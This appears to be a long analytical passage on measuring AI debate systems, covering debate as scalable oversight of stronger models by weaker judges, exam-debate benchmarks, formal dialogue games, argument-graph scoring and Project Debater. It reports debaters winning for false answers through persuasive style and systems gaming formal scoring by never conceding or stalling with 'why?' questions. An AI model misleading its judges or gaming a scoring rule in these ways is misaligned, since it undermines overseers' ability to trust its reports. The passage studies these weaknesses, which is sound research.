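The two ratings together show differences that a single rating does not. Suppose a developer makes two improved versions of a baseline debater, one that finds better evidence and one that writes more attractively.

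| Debater | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Win rate against baseline | Judge accuracy when it debates its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | −20 | 50% | 61% |
| Better evidence | 180 | 20 | 60% | 72% |
| Better style | 140 | 60 | 61% | 61% |

The 60% in the second row is the average of the improved debater's win rates on the two sides. When it argues for the correct answer, it has 180 points to the baseline's −20, a lead of 200, so it wins 76% of the time. For the incorrect answer, it has 20 points to the baseline's 60 and wins 44% of the time. The stylist wins 72% of the time with the correct answer and 50% with the incorrect one, an average of 61%.

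The two improved debaters would get about the same rating in an ordinary tournament. Better style raised one debater's rating by 80 points on both the correct and incorrect sides, so its advantage when arguing for the correct answer did not change. Better evidence raised the other's rating by 120 points on the correct side and only 40 on the incorrect side, so judges who hear that debater argue against itself are right more often than before.

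Khan and colleagues' real debaters resembled the second row. Debaters with higher overall ratings had larger gaps between their two ratings, and judges were more accurate when these debaters argued against copies of themselves. They also used more verified quotations. At least for these stories, lying was harder than refuting a lie, and the difference grew as the debaters improved.

Part of the gap may reflect unwillingness to defend a false answer. Language models trained to be honest often conceded when their assigned answer was wrong, even when their instructions forbade it. When a debater concedes, the judge learns the right answer without having to weigh arguments. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make concessions rarer. They also recommend tuning debaters for win rate, because tuning for judge accuracy can reward debaters for conceding.

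The ratings also depend on the judge. In one pairing, a GPT-3.5 debater beat a GPT-4-Turbo debater 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 25% when Claude 2.1 judged and 30% when GPT-3.5 judged, although all three judges read the same transcripts. The gap between the debaters was therefore 262 Elo points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, but 144 with GPT-3.5. LLM judges also rated two of the weaker debaters 139 points apart, while human judges were about equally accurate with both.

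### Missing evidence or better inference

The judge in these experiments did not have the story, but the debaters could quote from it. The judge may therefore have improved from 48% to 76% because it followed good arguments, or only because the quotations were useful.

Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. LLM judges were least accurate with arguments alone, since a debater with the wrong answer could then make anything up. They were most accurate with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side on balance.

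The human judges' mistakes fit the same explanation. In 67% of the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% it had not responded adequately to its opponent. Judges drew an invalid conclusion in only 2%. A mistake could have several causes. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

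To choose a quotation, a debater has to work out which sentence in the story would settle the question and which ones the opponent is likely to use. This is only a narrow part of reasoning, and the judge has little to check beyond whether the quotation is relevant to the answer.

When the judge already has all the information, anything it gains must come from the arguments. Khan and colleagues also tested this setup, using GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge on ten standard sets of questions. On nine of them, GPT-4 was less accurate when judging a debate than when answering the question by the best ordinary method. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either.

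Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, made a fuller comparison between questions about hidden stories and questions the judge could see in full. With hidden stories, judges did best with debate, next best with consultancy, and worst unaided, as in earlier work. When judges saw the whole question, on problems in mathematics, logic and other subjects, debate was only slightly better than consultancy. It beat answering unaided for just one of four judges, and more persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

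The speed-camera debate belongs with these harder cases. Its judge already has the accident figures and is missing an inference, which no quotation supplies.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied when arguments help a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a critic read it and declared whether it agreed. Both then argued their positions to the judge, who had to decide whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

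No model had to argue for an answer that contradicted its own. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer than one in which half the consultants must defend a false answer assigned to them. It also means the critic may agree with the proposer, in which case there is no contest.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge that approves everything. If 74% of the solutions are right, such a judge is accurate 74% of the time without checking anything. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two scores. The judge that approves everything scores 0.85 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of about 0.43.

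| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with simpler instructions | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (no reliable effect) | 82%, 31% |
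| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (no reliable effect) | 67%, 53% |

The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem instead of relying on what the speakers said. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked less when a critic was present and treated its objection as testimony to summarise.

In those two pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues base their two conditions on these results, namely that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions are plausible, but both were met in three pairings and neither in two, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only one were met. The pairings that gained also included the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

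Whether debate worked depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. The more familiar explanation, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, does not account for the results, because all the critics were better at checking than at solving, including where debate failed.

Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. These false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A good critic could give the judge an input that made the program fail, or point to an example grid that contradicted the proposed rule. The judge already had everything needed to test such a claim, so the critic contributed an inference and not just missing facts. On the code problems, a second consultant arguing for its own solution did not provide the same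 benefit.

Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Similarly, in Khan and colleagues' earlier debates about stories, LLM judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

In these experiments, the debaters' answers to objections hardly affected who won. This weakens the best argument for using debate to test reasoning, which is that debaters have to answer objections they did not choose. The critic's opening was already a response to the proposer's solution, so criticism still mattered. An organiser who wants to know how well a system defends itself under attack would have to score the rebuttals separately.

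### Exam questions turned into debates

The experiments so far mainly test the procedure. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* compares debaters using 50 questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. The paper removes the wrong options, so the model that attacks the official answer has to propose its own alternative. The judge can pick a side after two to five rounds. If it is still undecided after the fifth, the official answer wins.

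Eleven models debated each other in every pairing and from both sides, for a total of 5,500 debates judged by GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 came first with 759 wins out of 1,000, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 718. The ranking was close to the one based on ordinary exam scores, with most models moving only one or two places.

The method's main attraction is that it resists cheating. Exam questions leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. To imitate such a leak, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 50 test questions. Its exam score rose from 50% to 82%, but its debating did not improve. The last column of the table was calculated from the reported win rates and the formula for judge accuracy.

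| Debater and opponent | Wins defending the official answer | Wins attacking it | Overall win rate | Official answer prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 12% | 17% | 55% |
| Trained Llama against DeepSeek V3 | 26% | 6% | 16% | 60% |
| Trained Llama against original Llama | 48% | 44% | 46% | 52% |

The researchers take the lower win rates as a sign that memorising answers can harm debating, but the samples are too small to support that. Each row covers about 100 debates, so an observed win rate of 46% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 56%, and the drop from 12% to 6% is a drop from six wins to three.

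The finding that the trained model gained nothing is more credible, though the debate format partly guarantees it. The defender receives the official answer and the attacker has to argue against it, so having memorised the answers helps neither side much. This makes debate a good way to remove the advantage of memorised answers, but it doesn't show that the remaining performance comes from reasoning. A model that had also memorised good explanations might well have gained.

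The last column is more troubling. The official answer won 52% of the debates between the two Llama models, even with undecided debates counted in its favour. Over all 300 debates in the table, it won 56%. The two matches against DeepSeek V3 somewhat understate the advantage of being right, because that advantage has less effect on the result when one debater is much stronger. GPT-4o, the judge in the main tournament, had answered 72% of the same questions correctly in the ordinary exam.

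Mistral 7B, the weakest debater, won only 10% of its debates against DeepSeek V3 when defending the official answer. The researchers offer this as evidence that the method identifies real competence, and DeepSeek V3 is certainly the more capable model. But the judge rejected the official answer in nine out of ten of these debates, presumably because DeepSeek V3 made a better case for its alternative than Mistral 7B could make for the official one.

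In a smaller tournament, six of seven LLM judges ranked four debaters in the same order. The seventh often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Judges can therefore agree on which debaters are better even if they seldom recognise which one is right.

### Claims on which people already have opinions

People are more likely to have firm views about vaccines and masks than about the plot of a science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They were asked to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. Scientific articles had established which claims were true.

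Each participant gave an initial answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, and participants could ask the systems questions.

| Participants | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 56.0% |
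| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream beliefs, but for sceptics the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

In the consultancies, where the speaker had no opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Participants who were wrong at first switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while those who were right at first switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. But because more participants started out right than wrong, consultants who disagreed with them changed 71 answers from right to wrong and 62 from wrong to right.

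The seven-point gain is far smaller than the 28 points human judges gained in Khan and colleagues' experiment, although both groups started at about the same level. One likely reason is that a verified sentence from a story can settle a question about that story, while a citation to one study seldom settles a medical question. Participants' opinions may also have made them harder to persuade.

Participants remained overconfident after both procedures. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Participants did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335.

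LLM judges with no special instructions were right 69.8% of the time after debates, almost exactly as often as people. When the researchers had them imitate the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%. The researchers also ran debates about climate claims, but only with LLM judges, so the results on people's prior beliefs come only from the COVID-19 debates.

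### Groups that criticise and revise

Debates about questions with known answers can be scored without a judge. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) had language models answer multiple-choice questions, criticise one another's answers, and then revise their own. This format, called multi-agent debate, has no winner and is scored by how many answers are correct after each round.

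After debating, four models of very different sizes improved as a group and drew closer together. Pecher then removed one part of the setup at a time. Models that received irrelevant text in place of criticism did not converge, and the weaker ones got worse. When each model revised its answers alone, its score barely changed. Groups of four identical models did not improve either, whatever the model's size. The improvement seems to have come from real criticism by a model that did not make the same mistakes.

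Pecher also read the exchanges on ten questions closely. Revised answers were right about 90% of the time after criticism that supported the right answer, and 53% of the time after criticism that supported a wrong one. The criticism may not have caused the difference, since both the critics and the model would tend to be right on easy questions. A majority that was wrong could persuade a model to drop a correct answer, and in every round of debate the largest model got one or two fewer of the ten questions right than when it revised alone. On a question about the exact words of a film quotation, the models didn't engage with one another's points, because reasoning couldn't settle it.

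Pecher proposes to turn this into a test, in which a fixed and varied group of critics challenges each model, and the model's score is the level at which its accuracy settles. The test would reward a model for giving up a wrong answer, which would lose it an ordinary debate, and penalise it for abandoning a right answer under pressure. The abilities to drop wrong answers and keep right ones are both part of reasoning quality, and a contest for a judge's vote measures neither directly. The critics would need to be the same for every model, because a strong model can't learn from a group of weak ones.

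### From checkable questions to open motions

On an open motion, an analyst can see how often a debater wins but can't tell which of those wins came from arguing for the better answer. In the earlier formulas, the analyst can observe only the sum of r and w, but the effect of truth depends on their difference. A debater that wins through better evidence would therefore look the same as one that wins through better style.

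Results from checkable questions could fill this gap if open motions worked similarly, but those results varied widely. Debaters arguing for the correct answer had a large advantage when they could quote a closed text and a program verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, the wrong side could make up a story in which its answer is correct. The advantage was smaller on medical claims, and it hardly existed in the exam debates, where the debaters argued without verified sources. Most tournaments on open motions resemble the exam debates in that the models argue largely from memory and the judge cannot independently check what they cite.

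The results on code and puzzles give some reason for optimism, since capable judges who did their own checking benefited from a critic. But few objections to a policy are as easy to test as whether a program fails on a given input. Elasky and colleagues themselves treat the extension to open-ended tasks as a hypothesis. Some motions also have no right answer, because the dispute is about values, such as how to weigh liberty against safety, rather than about what would happen.

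An organiser who adds checkable motions to a tournament to test its judges could also use them to learn about the debaters, if they resembled the open motions as closely as possible. In a tournament on public policy, for example, a motion might be that a particular study supports a particular conclusion. The organiser could then fit separate ratings for the right and wrong sides. If the leading debater were ahead by as much on the wrong side as on the right, its success on the open motions would probably owe little to better arguments. A larger lead on the right side would be encouraging, but only for open motions whose decisive points the judge can check about as easily as those of the checkable motions.

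## Debates scored by formal rules of argument

On an open motion, an organiser can score the structure of the debate instead of relying on a judge's overall impression. The structure includes who claimed what, who gave reasons for it, and which objections the other side answered. In a dialogue game, the debaters must use set moves, and fixed rules determine when one of them has lost. An argument graph maps a debate, with arrows showing which arguments attack or support which others, and a formula then uses the map to calculate a score for each argument.

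### Moves and commitments

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviewed the dialogue games that logicians and computer scientists had designed since about 1970. The games differ in detail but share most of their moves. The rules require a public record of each debater's commitments, which are the statements the debater has endorsed. These need not match the debater's beliefs. For example, a defendant who knows he is guilty can still commit himself to the statement that he is innocent.

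| Move | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Usual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a statement | Adds the statement | Ask why, claim the opposite, or concede |
| Ask why | None | Give reasons, or retract |
| Give reasons | Adds the reasons | Ask why about a reason, concede it, or (in some games) give a counterargument |
| Ask for the other side's opinion | None | Claim the statement, claim the opposite, or decline to commit |
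| Concede | Adds the opponent's statement | None |
| Retract | Removes the statement | None |

In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but denies that this makes the car safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul accepts that the newspapers reported this, but says they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga leaves this objection unanswered and points instead to the car's high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim.

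Under the simplest winning rule, Olga wins because Paul gave up, although he could have asked why a high top speed makes a car unsafe. Prakken's own version of the game uses a rule that does not require either side to surrender. Every move is either "in" or "out". A move is in if nobody has attacked it, if every attack on it is out, or if the opponent has surrendered to it. Otherwise it is out. The side that made the original claim is winning whenever that claim is in.

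Because asking why counts as an attack, a debater can avoid losing by challenging each new reason the opponent gives. Prakken calls this filibustering and describes two remedies. The debaters can agree beforehand on facts that nobody may dispute, or a referee can shift the burden of proof, so that the debater who keeps asking why must give an argument against the statement being challenged.

### The speed cameras in a dialogue game

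The speed-camera debate shows how much the outcome depends on the rule for deciding the winner. The fluent system claims that the cameras reduced accidents, and the terse system asks why. The fluent system answers that accidents at the ten junctions fell by 20%. The terse system concedes the fall but objects that it doesn't show what the cameras did, because junctions picked for a bad year tend to improve anyway. The fluent system has no reply, so it returns to the first question and gives another reason, that accidents also fell in other towns with cameras. The terse system repeats its point about the ten junctions.

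If a debater loses only by surrendering, this debate is a draw, since neither system has withdrawn its position. Under Prakken's rule, the moves stand as follows:

| Move | Attacks on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras reduced accidents | The question "why?" | In |
| The question "why?" | Both of the reasons below | Out |
| Reason: accidents at the junctions fell by 20% | The objection about a bad year | Out |
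| Objection: such junctions tend to improve anyway | None | In |
| Reason: accidents fell in other towns too | None | In |

The fluent system is winning because its reason about the other towns has not been rebutted. The terse system could reverse the result with one sentence, by pointing out that those towns had also picked sites with bad records. The rule rewards good reasoning here, because a better reasoner would have noticed that the same flaw affected both reasons. The table also shows why the terse system is losing, which a judge's overall verdict would not.

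But the terse system could have done equally well without any insight, by asking "why?" about the other towns and everything else the fluent system said. Ignoring the other towns would hurt it even more in a 1979 game by Mackenzie, which Prakken also reviews. In that game, a listener becomes committed to every claim it doesn't challenge, so the terse system would have endorsed the studies by keeping quiet.

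### The PERSUASIO debates

Robinson and colleagues built PERSUASIO, a platform based on the kind of game Prakken describes, and used it to compare formal success with persuasiveness. They staged 192 debates on government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The 13 human debaters were computer science students and did not know whether they faced a person or a model.

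Each debater argued from an assigned left-wing or right-wing position, in turns of up to five sentences. A debate was a draw if neither side had given up its original claim within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes if a person took part.

The researchers ran three models, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, in three configurations each. In the basic configuration, one model wrote each reply. The multi-agent configuration split the work into separate steps: identifying the moves the rules allowed, writing three candidate sentences for each move, picking the most persuasive and removing repetition. The third configuration added retrieval of arguments with the appropriate political leaning from a database.

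Robinson and colleagues showed crowdworkers two four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which of two speakers on the same political side had argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs. The researchers then fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to these judgments and another to the formal results.

The nine model configurations took the first nine places for persuasiveness. Under formal scoring, a human came first, and humans took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its table lists five.) Each cell in the next table gives a configuration's place out of 22 for persuasiveness, then its place under formal scoring.

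| Model | Basic | Multi-agent | Multi-agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3, 4 | 5, 11 | 1, 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9, 12 | 4, 3 | 2, 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8, 2 | 7, 8 | 6, 5 |

For all three models, the version with retrieval was the most persuasive but ranked below the basic version under formal scoring. The multi-agent setup without retrieval moved Grok 3 up nine places in the formal ranking and the other two models down. Robinson and colleagues conclude that these additions make a system more appealing without reliably making it more logical, and that there is a systematic gap between fluency and the strength of an argument.

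### How far the results support that conclusion

The humans did much better under formal scoring than in the crowd's ranking, but they did not do better than the models. Five of the top ten debaters were human, while a random order would put about six there, since 13 of the 22 debaters were human. The models' average place was 8.0 and the humans' was 13.9. The model placed higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model configuration with a human. So the formal results don't support the idea that people argue more logically than these models.

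Robinson and colleagues report a distance of 0.381 between the two rankings, which means that 38.1% of all pairs of debaters, or 88 out of 231, are in opposite orders. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, follows directly:

correlation = 1 − 2 × 0.381 = 0.24

With 22 competitors, the correlation between two unrelated rankings would differ from zero by more than about 0.30 one time in 20. A correlation of 0.24 is therefore compatible with no relationship. The paper calls its design exploratory and contains no significance test.

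The limited correlation between the two rankings comes from the models placing above most of the humans on both. Among the 13 humans alone, the rankings agree on 39 pairs and disagree on 39, as unrelated rankings would on average. This is not strong evidence that persuading and arguing logically are separate skills, because a very noisy ranking would produce the same pattern even if they were one skill, and the formal ranking of the humans must be noisy. The 48 debates involving people contain 60 human appearances, fewer than five per student on average, while each model configuration appeared about 36 times. With so few debates, some students would land near the top and others near the bottom by luck. The crowd's ranking is based on much more data, with 42 judgments for every pair of debaters.

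A larger problem is that PERSUASIO has no neutral referee to decide when a debater has lost. Each model judged whether its own replies conceded the debate, and GPT-4o judged the students' replies. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people in a debate also recognise for themselves when their position has failed, but they acknowledge that models may differ in how willing they are to concede.

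A system can therefore score well by refusing to concede, even if it reasons poorly. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so a system that never concedes scores at least 50% against every opponent and gains a full win whenever one gives up. It could do this by asking "why?" until the 40th turn. The instructions to the models even ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, although those are the only moves that can lose a debate. A system that conceded because the other side had persuaded it would have dropped in the ranking.

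The platform also has to recognise the moves in ordinary prose. On a test of 60 sentences, the models labelled moves with an average score of 0.60 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. They mostly confused asking why with asking for an opinion, an error that cannot decide a debate. A more serious error would be to treat a polite partial concession as a surrender, which could decide one. For example, someone who writes "I accept that waiting lists are too long" has not necessarily given up a case against more public spending.

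All the debates covered one topic, and some students told the researchers they were unsure of the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do. The basic version of Mistral Medium, which came second under formal scoring, never debated a human. The crowd's preference for these models' writing is well established, but the study does not show whether that writing hid weaker logic.

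### Scores in an argument graph

An argument graph avoids the problem of stubborn debaters, since the score does not depend on anyone's conceding. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* uses a scoring rule called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Each argument starts with a weight w between 0 and 1. Other arguments then raise or lower it, depending on their own scores. If the argument has only attackers, with scores a₁, a₂ and so on, then

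score = w × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

If it has only supporters, with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, then

score = 1 − (1 − w) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

An argument with both gets the average of the two results, and an argument with neither keeps its starting weight.

The core of the speed-camera debate has three arguments. The claim is that the cameras reduced accidents. The 20% fall supports the claim, and the terse system's objection attacks the inference from the fall. Suppose each argument starts with a score of 0.5. Nothing attacks or supports the objection, so it stays at 0.5. The objection lowers the score of the 20% fall to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. That remaining support raises the claim's score to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625.

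Without the objection, the claim would have scored 0.75, so the objection matters. But the claim still scores higher than the 0.5 it would have had with no evidence at all. Here the formula treats a nearly worthless reason as weak support, because an objection with a score of 0.5 can only halve its target. The fluent system also has other arguments, which the terse system left alone:

| Graph | Score of the claim |
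|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.50 |
| With the 20% fall as support | 0.75 |
| With the objection attacking the fall | 0.63 |
| With three more supports: other towns, slower drivers, the crossing | 0.95 |
| The same arguments, with the objection attacking the claim itself | 0.61 |

The fluent system's extra arguments leave the objection with almost no effect. Even at the maximum weight of 1, the objection would only lower the result from 0.95 to 0.94. The formula also treats the supporting arguments as independent, although the studies from other towns share the flaw in the local figures.

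The last row contains the same arguments, but whoever drew the graph treated the objection as an attack on the claim. Moving that arrow lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.61. The terse system never said that the cameras had failed, so the arrow should point to the 20% fall, but a hasty reader could easily point it at the claim. If the motion were only that the 20% fall shows the cameras worked, the objection would attack it directly and, with no relevant support, the motion would score 0.25. A careless scorer might still add the crossing and the slower drivers as supports, though neither affects what the fall shows.

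### What happens in real arguments

The same swamping occurs in real discussions. In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) had language models turn 384 discussions from the ChangeMyView forum into graphs, then tested how well the calculated score of the original poster's opinion indicated whether that person had changed their mind. Given one discussion that changed a view and one that did not, the best version would put them in the right order 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. A statistical model based on four counts, such as the number of direct attacks on the opinion, would do so 59% of the time.

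Bhargava and colleagues found that large numbers of supporting arguments outweighed the attacks, regardless of quality. Tripling the weight of every attack hardly helped. Attacks also became weaker when a long chain of arguments separated them from the main claim. This matters in a debate because a decisive objection often concerns a detail several steps from the motion. The poor predictions are a less serious problem, since people change their minds for reasons other than logic.

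One possible remedy is to give better arguments a higher starting weight. In *ARGORA* (2026), a language model rates each argument for relevance, evidence and logical soundness, and the average of these ratings becomes the argument's starting weight. The final scores then depend partly on a judge's taste, which the graph was supposed to exclude. *ARGORA* also warns that extreme starting weights can make the final scores insensitive to the attacks and supports. When Bhargava and colleagues based the weights on each argument's relevance to the main claim, the predictions became no better than guessing.

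If every argument starts with the same weight, the score doesn't reflect how good the evidence is. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* works through a debate about random breath tests for drivers. One argument is based on a report that crashes involving alcohol were 20% lower in American states with sobriety checkpoints. It scores 0.25 because another argument attacks it on the grounds that habitual drunk drivers don't respond to deterrence. The statement that many countries have seen no real fall in drink-driving has no source, but it scores 0.75 because another argument supports it. A sensible reader might well rank these two the other way round.

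The paper's main experiment tested whether language models would rank arguments as the formula does. Four models read the arguments in order, with no indication of which attacked or supported which. The arguments came from 19 short debates, averaging 13 arguments each, and from the three acts of the jury drama *Twelve Angry Men*, which had 39, 33 and 11.

With plain instructions, the average correlation between the models' rankings and the graph scores on the short debates was only 0.11. Step-by-step instructions with three worked examples raised it to 0.46, the best average result, and GPT-4o reached 0.54. On the play, the same instructions gave an average of 0.35, with 0.43 for the shortest act and about 0.3 for the two longer ones. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing which attacked which, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from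 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had evidently relied partly on the order of the conversation.

These correlations show that the models, which date from 2024, followed the formula only loosely. That doesn't show they judged the arguments badly, because a model that ranked the breath-test figures above the unsourced statement would have scored lower for it.

The models also tried to reconstruct the graphs. Their score combined the share of their arrows that were correct with the share of the real arrows they found. With the best instructions, they averaged 0.71 on the short debates and 0.59 on the play. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, scored 0.90 on the shortest act of the play and 0.39 on the longest. An automatic scorer that draws graphs this unreliably will often calculate an exact score from a graph that misrepresents the debate.

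There is better evidence that graphs make judges more consistent. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges rate how strongly each argument in a debate attacked each of the others. A fixed formula then turned those ratings into a ranking of the arguments. In debates with alternating turns, two judges' rankings put about 81% of pairs of arguments in the same order, compared with 65% when the judges ranked the arguments directly. Explaining the formula's standard to the judges without using the formula reduced their agreement in these debates.

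Averaging may explain part of this improvement. A debate with 20 arguments requires 380 separate ratings, and random errors in so many ratings largely cancel out, though errors that all the judges share do not. Misra and colleagues say that their scores measure neither truth nor persuasiveness, and the scores did not track human ratings of how convincing the arguments were. The scores should reflect whether an argument withstands the attacks made in the debate. By the paper's basic definition, an argument passes if every attack on it has itself been attacked, even weakly. The formula gives a weak counterattack less weight, but only if the LLM judge recognises that it is weak.

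### Winning formally while reasoning poorly

Formal rules can establish whether a debater answered an objection, but the answer may still be false. If one debater invents a study and its opponent doesn't challenge it, the claim stands. If the opponent does challenge it, the first debater can invent a source. Rules that include a system of logic can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone outside the debate has to check whether the premises are true.

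Good questions can also count as irrelevant under formal rules. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holidays, and finally whether all students are away in the summer. Only the last question reveals the point of the others. Prakken's own game doesn't allow this line of questioning, because each move must attack or surrender to an earlier one.

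A narrowly logical system has a different advantage. Suppose three independent studies find that speed cameras work, and each has a weakness that gives it a 30% chance of being misleading. The logical system can truthfully object that no single study proves its conclusion. If the fluent system has no answer, the in-or-out rule rejects all three studies. The logical system then wins every exchange, even though the studies together are strong evidence, with less than a 3% chance that all three are misleading. QuAD would combine the support from the three studies, but it would do the same if they shared one flaw and so were not independent.

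The terse system in the speed-camera debate stops once it has shown that the 20% fall proves little. Someone reasoning well about whether the cameras reduced accidents would go on to consider research that accounts for how the sites were chosen, which suggests that the cameras probably did reduce accidents. In PERSUASIO, a system opposing the motion would have lost by giving this answer, because it would have conceded its opponent's original claim.

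## Contests before human audiences

Human audiences can show whether a debate changed anyone's mind, which formal rules cannot. But most studies with human audiences set an AI system against people, not against another AI system. The exceptions include experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues on questions with known answers. In another, Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters to combine logic with persuasive rhetoric and to remember that winning was the main objective. Contests between AI and people cannot rank AI systems against one another, but they do show why audiences pick winners, and audiences probably apply much the same standards when both debaters are machines.

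### Project Debater

IBM spent seven years building Project Debater, a machine to debate human champions, and officially debuted it in San Francisco in February 2019. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the machine assembled its speeches from parts. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the motion or gave evidence, and estimated which side each sentence supported. It also drew on a store of general arguments that people had written or edited beforehand, such as the argument that banning something creates a black market. To prepare a rebuttal, it listed claims its opponent might make, listened for them, and answered the ones it recognised. A final program grouped the material by theme and fitted it into a template.

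On 78 test motions, about 42% of the content came from newspapers, 27% from the store of general arguments and 18% from stock phrases. Rebuttal made up the remaining 14% or so. The machine was narrower than a modern language model because it could use only material its programs could find in its sources.

Project Debater debuted against Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world debating championships, on the motion that preschool should be subsidised. As VentureBeat (2019) reported, Project Debater cited research on the benefits for poor children and on lower crime, and called such help a matter of basic decency. Natarajan argued that the subsidy was mainly a handout to the middle class, and that governments could do more for the most disadvantaged by spending the money elsewhere. His objection could stand even if all of Project Debater's evidence was right, because a subsidy that has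 these benefits may still do less good than another use of the same money.

The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that gained more votes between the two polls. Natarajan won because opposition to the subsidy rose from 13% to 30% (Synced, 2019), while support fell from 79% to 62% (WRAL TechWire, 2019). The machine lost even though about twice as many people still sided with it as with Natarajan. Both changes reflect the same net shift of 17 points from the machine to Natarajan, but VentureBeat took them to mean that 17% of the audience had moved in each direction and called the debate a draw.

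Almost 60% of the audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and only 20% said so of Natarajan. Most listeners evidently didn't base their vote on which speaker had taught them more. Natarajan's objection may have made the machine's facts seem irrelevant. His delivery may also have helped. Noam Slonim, who led the project, told Fortune (2019) that delivery was "human territory". Natarajan also had far more people left to convince, and a single debate can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

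The machine came closest to debating itself in public at the Cambridge Union in November 2019, on whether AI would do more harm than good. In *Debating with Robots*, Mitchell (2020) reports that it gave the opening speech for both sides, using about 1,100 short arguments sent in by the public. Mitchell found that each speech covered many points but developed them only superficially. Two people then spoke for each team, so the final vote was a weak measure of the machine's performance.

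### The same speeches on paper

Slonim and colleagues also compared Project Debater with other systems using only the text of opening speeches, with no live audience or opponent. They collected up to nine speeches on each of the 78 motions and had crowdworkers rate each one without knowing where it came from. Two of the speeches were by expert human debaters, one came from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained further on speeches, and the rest came from other programs or consisted of arguments strung together. Sternlicht and colleagues later compared their LLM judges with these crowdworker ratings.

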